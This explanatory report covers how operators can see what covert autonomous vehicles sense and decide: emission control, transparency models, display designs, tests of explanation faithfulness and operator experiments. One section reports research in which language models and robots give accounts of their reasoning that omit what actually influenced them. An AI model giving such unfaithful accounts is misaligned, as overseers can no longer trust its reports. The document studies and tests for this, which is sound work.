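# Showing operators what an autonomous vehicle senses and does when it must stay undetected

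## Why operators need to see inside, and why hidden vehicles cannot show them

An autonomous vehicle, which may drive, fly, sail or dive, chooses some of its own actions while carrying out a task that a person has given it. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (June 2016), which advised the US Department of Defense, distinguishes autonomy from automation by this ability to choose. An automated system follows rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous one can develop several courses of action and select among them, using what it knows about the world, itself and its situation.

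Such vehicles run under supervisory control, in which an operator sets a task, the vehicle senses its surroundings and acts, and the operator watches and may intervene. The operator answers for the vehicle's use and, in military work, often keeps the final say. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes on people working with intelligent machines, lists familiar problems with this job: operator errors, trouble keeping track of the situation, and misplaced trust in the machine.

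A reconnaissance vehicle might spend an hour travelling to an area and another hour searching it. It then reaches a decision point that the operator approved beforehand. If it has found a target, it stays to monitor it for another hour; otherwise, it leaves. Ninety minutes after launch, the operator knows from the plan that the vehicle should be searching. But the operator can't tell from the plan whether the vehicle reached the area, or whether it has already detected a target's faint engine noise and misclassified it as a fishing boat, in which case it will leave when it should stay.

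An operator with a good interface and an open link could see what the vehicle senses and does. Transparency is how well an interface lets the operator understand a vehicle's perception, reasoning, intentions and likely results. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it in much the same way, and its SAT model sorts the information into three levels: current state and plans, reasoning, and projected outcomes. An interface that works gives the operator situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described in 1995 as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The reconnaissance vehicle's operator might perceive a slow contact to the north, understand that it is the ship the vehicle was sent to find, and project that the vehicle will therefore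 stay past the second hour.

Chen and colleagues argue that an interface should calibrate operators' trust in a vehicle, not simply increase it. Operators with calibrated trust rely on the vehicle when it is right and override it when it is wrong, so if an interface reveals that a vehicle is unreliable, its operator should trust it less. Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle classifies a contact as its target. If the operator overrules a correct classification, researchers call the mistake disuse, and the most likely cause is a history of false alarms. Accepting a wrong classification is called misuse. Complacent operators also stop checking, so they miss problems that set off no alert. Overruling a wrong classification helps only if the operator's own correction is sound, and Chen and colleagues count a bad correction as a separate kind of error.

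All of these cases assume that the operator sees the classification before the vehicle acts on it. When the vehicle keeps silent, often nobody does, so the operator must decide how far to trust it mainly before launch, when choosing whether to send it and under what rules.

### The barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board regarded trust as central to wider military use of autonomy and named six barriers to it, including the five described here. A machine may sense and reason so differently from a person that the two make different assumptions about the same scene. It may also fail to detect that its battery is low, that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, or that someone is feeding it false satellite-navigation signals. Operator and machine may have a poor understanding of each other's goals, as in airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew tried to stay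 on the approach path while the flight computer tried to abandon the landing. Poorly designed interfaces can slow people down when time is short. Machines that learn can change so much that the tests they passed no longer apply.

The remaining barrier bears most directly on hidden vehicles. The Board called it "low observability, predictability, directability, and auditability", and it gave each word a definite sense:

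- A machine is observable if its human and machine teammates can get at the relevant information about its current state and effects.
- It is predictable if it also gives enough advance indication for them to anticipate what it will do.
- It is directable if they can step in to correct or stop it in good time.
- It is auditable if it keeps a record of the reasoning behind its decisions, one that nobody can alter and that people can follow afterwards.

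Hiding affects these four properties differently. Observability and directability suffer most because they need a working link during the mission. A plan that operator and vehicle share before launch can provide some predictability. Auditability requires only that the vehicle keep a good record on board and return with it. Researchers use the term displaced transparency for moving explanation to before or after the mission in this way. It leaves a gap during the mission, where the Board wanted none. The Board's recommendations rested on two demands: that designers build a trustworthy system, and that people can tell, once it is in use, whether it is still working reliably and within its competence. A silent vehicle can fully meet the first demand and still leave its operator unsure whether it is working reliably or within its competence.

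The other barriers grow too. A vehicle that fails to detect a problem will not break silence to report it, so an operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the mission is going well or has gone wrong unnoticed. The Board also pointed out that commercial autonomous systems rarely face an intelligent adversary trying to defeat them. Vehicles that must stay undetected have such an adversary by definition.

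### What silence costs

Navies have long used emission control, or EMCON, the deliberate restriction of radio, radar, acoustic and other emissions to avoid detection. A June 2023 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* compares it more to a dimmer than to an on/off switch. At one extreme, a force turns off everything that transmits. Short of that, it may let one ship use its radar and pass the results to the rest, or it may transmit only during communication windows fixed in advance.

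Every setting has drawbacks. Without radar, a ship's crew can detect less of what is around them, and limiting radio use leaves them fewer ways to communicate with everyone else. Flying aircraft from a ship under strict radio silence is more dangerous. According to the article, American crews and staffs have grown used to video calls and email and are poorly prepared to do without them.

The article is about crewed warships, though, where the loss is limited because a silent ship still has a captain aboard who can look at the charts and question the watch. One of the article's remedies, letting the commander on the scene decide without first asking permission, depends on this. On an uncrewed vehicle, emission control separates the vehicle from the person responsible for it, and nobody on board can interpret the situation in that person's place.

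This difficulty applies only to vehicles whose usefulness depends on the adversary not knowing they are there. Other uncrewed vehicles do not have to hide. For example, the same article also suggests having uncrewed ships radiate openly so that the crewed ships near them can stay quiet.

### The Royal Navy's requirement

A 2019 British requirement called for both concealment and human control. In the Defence and Security Accelerator's *Competition document* (2019), the Ministry of Defence offered £2.5 million to convert an existing crewed submersible into a large autonomous one, so that the Royal Navy could learn what such a vessel can and cannot do. By the end of its trials, the vessel had to be able to gather intelligence covertly and operate independently for at least three months, at ranges of up to 3,000 nautical miles (about 5,600 km). The accelerator ruled out bids that depended on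 a crew, a tether or constant remote control.

Bidders had to explain how they would test an operator's ability to task the vessel remotely, re-task it and abort its mission. The same list includes low noise, covert communications and "situational awareness". It is unclear whether that last term refers to the awareness of the vessel or of the people in charge of it.

To abort a mission, operators need a reason as well as a way to get the order to the vessel. Some reasons can come from elsewhere, such as an intelligence report or a change of policy. But if the vessel itself is behaving badly, the evidence has to come from the vessel, which sends very little in the three sample missions at the end of the document.

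One sample mission extends the reconnaissance example from hours to months. The submarine leaves harbour by itself, travels under water to a sea area and watches the traffic for up to three months with electronic, acoustic and optical sensors. A vessel of interest passes, and the submarine reports it to control and keeps watching. That is the only report in the scenario, and the operator would not learn from it which ships the submarine dismissed, or why.

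In another sample mission, the submarine patrols a barrier against enemy submarines, recognises the sound of one and identifies it as hostile. It covertly reports this and returns to its station, unless control gives it a new task. Whoever assigns that task relies on an identification the machine made alone. In the last sample mission, the vessel lays a sensor package on the seabed. It rises to periscope depth and waits for a "go code", then dives, delivers the package, leaves the area, rises again and sends a "complete code", so between the two codes the operator can only infer its progress from the plan.

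These are short scenarios for testing an experimental vessel, not doctrine, and a real message could carry more than a code. Still, they seem to present it as normal that a vessel might work for three months and report on that work in one sentence.

The Royal Navy now has a vessel of this class, XV Excalibur, which is 12 metres long, displaces 19 tonnes and came out of a project named Cetus. One of the project's aims is to build trust in autonomy (Submarine Delivery Agency, *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, December 2025). During an exercise in July 2025, a team in Australia controlled Excalibur in British waters from more than 10,000 miles away, and the Royal Navy (2025) announced that it had successfully tested communication with the vessel while submerged. So neither distance nor depth rules out a link. The Navy did not say in its announcement whether an adversary could have detected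 the link.

Some engineering makes operators wait longer to learn what a hidden vehicle is doing. Excalibur has been to sea with a quantum clock that keeps accurate time without outside signals, which the Submarine Delivery Agency says lets a submarine stay submerged and covert for longer. The clock helps the vessel navigate, but it doesn't show operators what the vessel is doing during those longer dives.

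An operator also has more to answer for when the vehicle is armed than when it only watches. At a test centre in Scotland on 13 September 2026, Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, according to Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). The launch was a proof of concept for fitting one country's weapon to another's vessel, and does not show that Excalibur chooses targets.

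### How informing the operator exposes the vehicle

A hidden vehicle can give itself away through its transmissions, through the operator's own equipment and through its movement.

Transmitting is the most obvious way for a hidden vehicle to reveal itself. A receiver can measure the direction a radio signal came from, and two receivers in different places can estimate the sender's position. In the Second World War, the German submarine command required boats hunting in packs to check in by radio at least once a day, and Allied escorts followed the bearings to the boats. Those messages kept headquarters informed, which is what an operator wants from an autonomous vehicle.

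The operator's equipment also emits radio signals, and in Ukraine, Russian forces use such signals to find and kill drone operators. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reports that Russia's Rubicon unit hunts these operators, and prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat* reports that it uses radio reconnaissance to find them up to 10 km from the front. The operators respond by disguising their antennas, changing launch sites and moving only when they must, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*. All three outlets draw on reporting by the *Financial Times*, so they are not three independent sources. The comparison is imperfect because many of these pilots steer their drones by continuous radio link, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous vehicle could transmit far less.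 But an adversary can still search for any control station that transmits, and finding one may reveal that a vehicle is operating nearby.

Movement exposes a vehicle in two ways. First, a vehicle may have to go somewhere riskier to use a link, as the British submarine does when it rises to periscope depth to wait for its code. Second, its movements can reveal what it is doing. When the reconnaissance vehicle stops searching and settles near one ship, both an ally and the ship's crew can learn that it has found its target, without any message, if they can see it.

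### Hiding the content and hiding the message

Encryption does not remove any of these dangers. It prevents anyone without the key from reading a message, but an eavesdropper can still learn that somebody transmitted, when and for how long, and perhaps from where. The German submarines enciphered their reports, but the escorts could take a bearing on the transmissions without deciphering them.

Covert communication has the harder aim of hiding from the adversary that any message exists. The British competition includes covert communications in its list of tests, and its barrier patrol has the submarine report covertly. A vehicle can encrypt any amount of data, but there are mathematical limits on how much it can send without an alert listener noticing.

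A hidden vehicle can receive orders more safely than it can reply. Receiving a radio message need not involve emitting anything, so control can broadcast an order to a silent vehicle, whose only risk is moving to a depth where it can receive the signal. The vehicle has to take the greater risk of replying to tell operators what it has sensed, why it reacted and what it will do next.

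## What the display shows and where its information comes from

During a mission, even an operator with an open link can't follow everything the vehicle's software records, from raw sensor readings to every route it compared, so designers have to choose what to put on the screen. Much of the research on that choice starts from the SAT model.

### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues built the SAT model by applying Endsley's three steps of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) to the vehicle itself:

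- Level 1 covers what the vehicle is doing and trying to do: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities that its software took into account.
- Level 3 covers what should happen next: the predicted consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, unlike the SAT levels, which describe the information an interface supplies. An operator can have poor situation awareness even when the screen shows all three SAT levels, because they were busy, misread an icon or never looked.

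The model also borrows from a way of programming agents that divides their software into beliefs (information about the world), desires (goals they might pursue) and intentions (goals they have committed to). These terms name parts of a program and don't imply that it has a mind. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) makes similar distinctions for army crews who control robotic vehicles. An action is what the vehicle is doing now, a goal is the state the crew wants to reach, and an intention is the sequence of actions that leads there. For example, the reconnaissance vehicle might turn north (its action) as part of a detour around an obstacle (its intention) while still heading for the search area (its goal). An operator who sees only the turn can't tell whether the goal has changed.

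A third basis is research on why people trust machines, which links trust to a machine's purpose, process and performance. An operator should know what the vehicle is for, whether its methods suit the task and how reliable it has been, including where it tends to fail. Chen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that is unreliable on certain terrain but marks threats accurately.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues argue that transparency does not have to work this way, so an interface may leave a level out. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. For example, "Turning north, arriving 12 minutes late" is enough for someone who has ten seconds to decide whether to intervene and already has good grounds to trust the vehicle's reasoning. An operator who must later justify the decision, or who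 suspects that the vehicle has misidentified something, needs more information.

Leaving out a level also saves effort, because the operator has less to read. But some information reduces the operator's work. For example, if the vehicle calculates its own arrival time, the operator doesn't have to. Researchers have since tested how much each level helps operators, with mixed results.

The levels overlap. Chen and colleagues, for example, list a vehicle's past performance under both reasoning and outcomes. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist of questions than as a way to classify information.

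### Lyons's models

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed another checklist in 2013. It sorts information by what it is about. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes four models that a robot's operator needs:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it pursues that purpose. If it can override a human order, the operator should know that this may happen, when and why.
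- The task model covers what the robot is doing now: its goal, its progress, its abilities and its tendency to make errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environmental model covers how it senses its surroundings and what it has made of them, such as a possible threat or a shortage of time.

Lyons's example for the analytical model is a robot that looks for emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If someone has compromised the ground sensors, an operator who knows the robot uses them will know to distrust the result and can take over, whereas an operator who sees only a marked zone on a map has no reason to doubt it.

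The task model roughly matches SAT level 1 and the analytical model matches level 2. The environmental model covers information that the SAT levels leave in the background. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) describes it as awareness of constraints such as weather, terrain and threats, while Bhaskara also includes how the system senses them. Knowing how the system senses them is especially useful when the vehicle is far away, because the operator cannot check the surroundings by eye. Lyons has two further models about the people, one for who is responsible for which task and one for whether the operator is tired or overloaded.

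Lyons and Havig suggest that, in military work, the most important intent for a robot to share may be why it departed from its plan, along with the consequences. Their civilian example is a robot that leaves its planned route after a natural disaster because it needs flexibility to search for survivors. An operator who does not know the reason may override the robot and send it back, since a good detour can look the same as a malfunction on a map.

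### Two displays built on the SAT model

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how the time users have to look at a display shaped the designs in two US military research projects. The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) project developed a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad and carries supplies. Soldiers who may come under fire have time only to glance at its display. The planner in the other project, IMPACT, helps one operator direct several air, ground and sea vehicles that protect a coastal base, and that operator has time to compare plans.

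The ASM's "at-a-glance" module consists of a few icons. One shows the robot's current goal, another shows the main factor behind it, and a third shows a predicted loss, such as battery charge. One red square beside the third icon means a low loss, two mean a moderate loss and three mean a severe loss. A faint square marks a possible loss, so a battery with one solid and one faint square means that the robot will lose one level of energy and may lose a second. On the map, a large, faint ring around a hazard shows the soldier that the robot's software has only a rough location for it.

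The icons come from the same software that selects the robot's goals. According to Chen and colleagues, that software first turns sensor data into an organised description of the surroundings. A program called Goal-Driven Autonomy then works with the robot's current and desired states, the actions that could take it from one to the other, and outside events that may force a change. It passes those events to the transparency module. Perelman and colleagues note that the icons change when the robot switches goals.

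Cha and colleagues point out that such a small display shows a soldier the robot's main motive but not how heavily it weighed against the others. The robot might be avoiding a road almost entirely because of enemy fire, or because enemy fire narrowly outweighed a low battery, and the icon would be the same. They suggest letting soldiers call up the underlying logic on request. A later version of the display added a second row of icons showing some of that logic, such as a loud noise or the sight of the squad lying down.

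With IMPACT, the operator starts by calling a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre that the software adapts to the situation, much as a sports team adapts a rehearsed move. The software then offers its preferred plan, A, and an alternative, B. In the version that Cha and colleagues describe, the display has three parts:

- Two maps, one for each plan, show the vehicles and their routes. A larger icon means a faster vehicle, a number gives the time to its destination, and a faint icon means that its abilities or arrival time are uncertain.
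- A comparison chart rates both plans on time, sensor coverage, fuel and general capability. Each plan is a circle that sits higher on the scale the better it does. The software's most important criterion is on the left and has the widest column. A hollow circle marks an uncertain rating.
- A text panel gives the reasoning, the predicted results and any assumptions. In one example that Bhaskara quotes, the software does not know how long a search for a man will take and assumes that it will be quick.

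The stated assumption is probably the most useful part of that last message because the operator can check it, which the word "uncertain" alone would not allow. For example, an operator who has just read a report of thick fog can see that the search may not be quick, and that the case for plan A depends on a quick search.

An earlier version, which showed the reasoning for the plans as vertically stacked pie charts, worked less well. People had to compare the charts piece by piece and made little use of the map. The redesign put both plans on one scale. Two interfaces can therefore provide the same SAT levels but differ greatly in how easy they are to use.

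The IMPACT project also considered what to show when a vehicle loses contact. Drawing on work by the designers Kilgore and Voshell, Chen and colleagues describe a map with a red cross where the link failed, labelled with the time. A dashed line shows where the vehicle was going, and a second one shows where it is programmed to go after losing contact. A solid circle marks where it will go once contact returns. Everything after the red cross comes from the plan, since no new data arrives. If a vehicle keeps silent on purpose, the display would rely on the plan in this way for most of the mission.

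### One diversion, field by field

Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle from the earlier example travels underwater and, for now, has an open link. Partway through the hour-long journey to its search area, it detects an object ahead and turns. A display could explain the turn as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Field | What the operator sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Probable fishing net, 600 metres ahead | Software that classifies sonar echoes |
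| Confidence | 80% | The classifier's score, corrected against past results |
| Sensor health | Sonar normal; camera poor in murky water | Self-tests and comparisons between sensors |
| Rule triggered | Go around if the chance of a net is above 30% | Mission rules loaded before launch |
| Action | Turning to pass north of the object | Control software |
| Alternative rejected | Hold course: expected loss of 32 minutes | Route planner |
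| Expected delay | 12 minutes, likely range 10 to 15 | Forecast from route, speed and current |

The object and the action belong to SAT level 1, the rule and the rejected alternative to level 2, and the delay to level 3. Confidence and sensor health are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues put uncertainty about predictions in level 3, but here the uncertainty is about the present, namely whether the object ahead is a net. Lyons's environmental model covers this kind of uncertainty better.

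Each field lets the operator catch a different mistake. If intelligence reports show that nobody fishes in the area, the operator can question how the vehicle identified the object. If the sonar failed its last self-test, the operator can give the confidence value little weight. The rule may be too cautious for an urgent mission. The rejected alternative explains why the vehicle didn't simply carry on, which is what an operator is most likely to ask.

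People tend to underrate changes in probability near the ends of the scale, such as a rise from 95% to 99%, which takes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, though they say the research is far from clear. In one experiment that Cha and colleagues describe, people were better at identifying icons as hostile or friendly when the icons were blurred to show uncertainty than when a probability accompanied them. For the diversion, a blurred net might work better than "80%", but the operator would have no number to compare with the 30% rule.

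### From sensor to screen

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes how one real system, Drone Response, produces such fields. The system coordinates several drones in emergencies. Each drone has a state machine, a program that moves from one task to the next when a specified event occurs. The drone detects events in its own sensor data or receives them in messages. It sends its position, battery level, health and current task to a ground station, where separate programs combine the data into models of the mission. The operator's screens show information from those models.

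The drone's software builds a simplified model of the world, messages carry part of the software's information to the ground station, and the ground station turns it into pictures. An error or delay at any step can make the display wrong or out of date. Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that a still picture of the system goes out of date within seconds, and they recommend views that update continuously and keep a history so that people can examine past decisions.

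The object in the diversion example starts as a pattern of sonar echoes. A classifier compares the pattern with those it learned in training and scores each possible label. Designers must decide how high a score must be for the vehicle to report an object. With a low threshold, the vehicle reports more nets but also more patches of weed. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, reports that users in one computer-vision study wanted different settings for different jobs, and suggests that designers could provide a dial.

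A raw score is not yet a confidence that an operator can use. A score of 0.8 should mean that about eight in ten such contacts turn out to be nets, and engineers can check this only against cases where somebody later found out what the object was. The figure also depends on how common nets are. Suppose that one object in five on this route is a net, that a net produces this kind of echo 80% of the time, and that anything else does so 5% of the time. The chance that this object is a net is then

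(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

The calculated chance also depends on whether the sonar is working. If a fault makes it return this echo from everything ahead, the echo carries no information and the chance falls back to 20%. That is below the rule's 30% threshold, so the vehicle should have held its course. Software that failed to detect the fault would still display 80%, name the correct rule and turn the vehicle unnecessarily.

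Something similar happened in the fatal crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite. Because of a false reading that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep, an automatic system pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A display showing only the rule and the action would have described the system's behaviour accurately, but the pilots also needed to know that the measurement behind it was wrong.

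The age of the information also matters. Bhaskara describes a convoy experiment in which operators received a route recommendation with a reason, dense fog, and in one condition also the time of the fog report. The time seemed to create ambiguity, because operators had to judge whether an hour-old report still applied. But without it, they would not have been told that the report was an hour old.

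Holder and colleagues recommend working out these dependencies before designing the display. In one project they describe, the designers of an assistant for junior cyber-security analysts listed what the software needed and produced at each SAT level, and how uncertain each item was. They then worked out what the analyst needed from the software. For the diversion, such a list would show that the confidence field is worthless without the sensor-health field.

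### Watching rules at work

If a vehicle follows explicit rules, a display can show them as they run. Robots often use reactive plans, which are ordered sets of rules that the software checks many times a second. The robot acts on the highest-priority rule whose conditions hold. A simple plan for the reconnaissance vehicle might rank "avoid collision" highest, then "go around nets", then "travel to the search area".

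Andreas Theodorou, Robert Wortham and Joanna Bryson developed a viewer for such plans called ABOD3. It draws the plan as a tree and highlights the active parts as the robot moves. When the vehicle turns, the operator would see "travel" go dark and "go around nets" light up. The viewer shows the control program's own activity, so it does not have to generate an explanation.

*Improving Robot Transparency* (2017) tested a live display of a robot's plan on people who knew nothing about the robot's program. In an online study, 45 people watched a video of a small wheeled robot that moved around a room looking for humans. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 also saw the live plan beside it. When asked what the robot was doing and why, people averaged 1.86 out of 6 for accuracy without the plan and 3.39 with it. More people judged that the robot was "thinking" when they saw the plan (65%, compared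 with 36%), but ratings of its intelligence hardly differed. People who watched the robot in person also understood it better with the display beside them.

The gain was large, but the average viewer who saw the plan still missed much of what the robot was doing. The robot and its plan were also small. A vehicle on a long mission may have hundreds of rules, and a tree that flickers several times a second might suit an engineer looking for a fault better than an operator with other work to do. The increase in "thinking" is also a reason for caution, because a display can make a machine seem more like a person without making it seem, or be, any cleverer.

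### Explanations from a planner

Other vehicles compare possible actions and choose the one with the best expected result, instead of following rules in a fixed order. A common mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the software cannot directly observe the true situation, such as whether the object is a net. It keeps a probability for each possibility, updates these after every observation, and uses them to calculate the expected result of each action, including what may follow later.

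The diversion needs only one step of this. Suppose getting caught in a net would delay the vehicle by 40 minutes on average. With an 80% chance of a net, holding course has an expected delay of 0.8 × 40 = 32 minutes. Going around to the north adds 12 minutes and to the south 20, so the planner chooses north. Holding course becomes the worse choice when the chance of a net exceeds 12 / 40, which is where the 30% rule comes from.

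An explanation drawn directly from this calculation can give the most likely object, the penalty for each option and the point at which the decision would have changed, as in "north, because a net is likely; below 30%, would have held course". Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, generated explanations from a POMDP for a simulated robot that scouted buildings ahead of a human teammate. Some explanations gave the robot's confidence in its assessment, and others listed what its sensors had and had not detected.

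An explanation drawn from the planner has the advantage of using the same numbers that produced the action. But a real planner may compare thousands of sequences of actions, and a short explanation has to leave most of them out, so somebody has to decide which of the omitted ones mattered. If the operator disagrees because their model of the task differs from the planner's, the explanation may also have to correct one of the two models, which researchers call model reconciliation.

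The costs are also human judgements. Someone decided that a tangled vehicle loses 40 minutes, and that only minutes count when judging the detour. Cha and colleagues describe an experimental interface by Shaikh and Goodrich that makes such choices visible by letting the user balance "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". In one version, three sliders share 100 units, so giving more weight to stealth takes weight from the other two. An operator who had set those sliders would more easily understand why the vehicle took a slow, quiet detour.

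### Explanations of learned controllers

A learned controller is typically a neural network that engineers have trained to turn sensor data into steering commands. It computes those commands through millions of numerical operations and has no rule or table of penalties to read out, so researchers try to reconstruct what influenced the output.

Saliency methods produce a heat map over the input. A simple one measures how much the controller's score for "turn north" would change if each point in a sonar image became slightly brighter, then colours the points with the greatest effect. The map marks only a location. If the coloured area covers a net, the controller could be responding to the net, to a shadow beside it or to the texture of the seabed there, so an operator may be wrong to conclude that the vehicle turned because of the net.

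Concept methods look inside a network for ideas that people already have, such as "net". Researchers collect inputs with and without nets and look for a consistent difference in the network's internal activity. They can then check whether that pattern was present when the vehicle turned. But a network can carry information that it does not use, so to show that the pattern affected the steering, researchers have to strengthen or weaken it and see whether the steering changes.

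Some heat maps fail basic checks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image-recognition networks with random ones, yet several well-known methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps were picking out edges in the picture and could not have been explaining the network's decisions. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested what heat maps suggested about game-playing programs by changing the games. They concluded that the maps are useful for forming hypotheses about a program's behaviour but not for confirming them.

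### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation reports what caused the behaviour. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how clear or convincing it sounds. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire, developed with 1,223 participants, that measures how explainable, predictable and easy to read a robot seems. It explicitly measures perceived transparency, so a robot with smooth but false explanations could get a high score.

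Some explanations give no cause that engineers can test. Lyons and Havig suggest that a robot could tell its human partner that its recommendation is in the partner's best interests, based on its assessment of the partner's goals. That might reassure the partner, but the robot could say it about almost any recommendation. Engineers can check an explanation such as "I turned because of a net" because it names a specific cause, which could be wrong.

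The basic test is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. To test the explanation for the diversion, engineers could replay the recorded sensor data in a simulator with the net's echo removed. If the vehicle holds its course, the explanation has passed one test. If it still turns north, something else was probably responsible. They could then restore the echo and change things that the explanation left out, such as the depth of the water. If a small change in depth also stops the turn, the explanation was incomplete.

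One replay is rarely enough because many controllers involve some randomness, so engineers need to compare how often the vehicle turns with and without the net over many runs. If it turns in 95 of 100 runs with the net and 90 of 100 without it, the net had little to do with the turn, even though the vehicle almost always turns when the net is there.

The test can miss the cause of a turn when the vehicle has two sufficient reasons to make it, such as a net and a shallow ridge behind it. Removing the net then changes nothing, even though the net triggered the turn in the recorded run. Engineers would have to remove both and restore them one at a time. Crude editing can also distort the result, because a blank patch in a sonar image may be unlike anything in the controller's training data, and the vehicle may react to the patch. Filling the gap with something realistic, such as open water from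 the same recording, reduces this risk.

A faithful explanation can describe a mistake. In an ASM study that Cha and colleagues describe, the simulated robot sometimes misread its squad's actions. The soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot classified this as taking cover from enemy fire and began evasive action. "Evading, because the squad is under fire" would have been a faithful explanation, because the false classification caused the behaviour. It would also have shown the soldiers what had gone wrong. A more plausible explanation, such as "going around the obstacle", would have hidden the error.

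### Robots that narrate what they do

Faithfulness is hardest to judge when a robot's explanation is in fluent language. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Some first write out intermediate steps, such as a description of the scene and a plan. Such a model might explain the diversion by writing, "There is a fishing net ahead, so I will pass to the north." An operator would probably find this easier to follow than a heat map or a table.

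But the model learned to write such sentences from examples, and training rewarded it for text that resembled them. A sentence can fit the scene and the movement without affecting the movement, because the network may use the camera image to produce the turn and the sentence through separate routes. A second language model's description of the robot's behaviour afterwards is even weaker evidence of why it moved, because that model may have no access to what happened inside the controller and can only offer a plausible reason.

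Experiments on language models show this gap. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages may not apply to newer models or to robots, since the questions were text-only and the models date from early 2025. Researchers can still use the method on robots, because they can plant a cue in a camera image as easily as in a question.

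Good performance by a robot that writes out its reasoning does not show that the text guides its actions, which is a further reason for caution. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), by William Chen and colleagues, examined why vision-language-action models perform better when they learn to write out reasoning. Part of the benefit came from the training, which improved the models' internal representations. The robot could skip the written reasoning during operation and still keep a substantial improvement, while choosing its actions about three times as fast. The researchers also found that using the text while choosing an action can help.

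To test whether the vehicle relies on its narration, engineers can edit the text before the model produces the movement. They could leave the sonar and camera data alone and replace "There is a fishing net ahead" with "The water ahead is clear". If the vehicle still turns, it was not relying on that sentence. If it goes straight, the sentence did influence the turn, but something the text never mentioned may have too, so the engineers would still have to vary the sensor data.

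Until a model has passed such tests, designers would do better to take the fields in the diversion table from the software that measured, classified and steered, and to label the narration as a separate account. If the narration gives a net as the reason for a diversion but the log contains no net-like echo, the operator then has a reason to distrust the narration, and perhaps the vehicle as well.

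## What experiments show about operators

Since about 2015, researchers have tested these displays on people at simulated control stations. In a typical experiment, software recommends plan A to a participant, often a university student, and offers plan B as an alternative. Plan A is usually better, but sometimes plan B is. The researchers vary how much the software shows about its recommendation, then count how often participants accept plan A when it is better and reject it when it is worse. These two rates directly measure whether trust is calibrated, which a questionnaire can't do because it records only how much participants say they trust the software.

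### Choosing between two plans

The IMPACT project produced the clearest figures. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Each participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans, the second added the planner's reasoning, and the third also showed the planner's projections and their uncertainty.

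In three of every eight missions, plan B was better because the planner had missed something, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence. Participants could work this out because, according to Bhaskara, they received four messages before each mission, two of which mattered to the choice.

| Display | Accepted A when A was right | Rejected A when A was wrong | Right choices overall |
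|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara reports the two rates for the fuller displays and the gain over the basic one, and the other figures are calculated from these. Participants with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had accepted plan A every time, which would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Showing reasoning improved both rates. Showing uncertainty made almost no difference to correct acceptances but helped participants catch many more bad plans.

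Participants can reject more bad plans simply by becoming more suspicious, in which case they will also reject more good ones. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from real skill at telling good plans from bad. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* illustrates the method with people looking for cancer in mammograms. The measure of skill, called sensitivity, is

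d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The averages in the table give roughly 0.8 for the basic display, 1.6 with reasoning and 2.1 with uncertainty as well. A companion measure, the criterion, captures the general leaning towards acceptance. It hardly changes when the display adds reasoning, so participants had become more discerning without becoming more suspicious. With uncertainty they became somewhat more cautious too.

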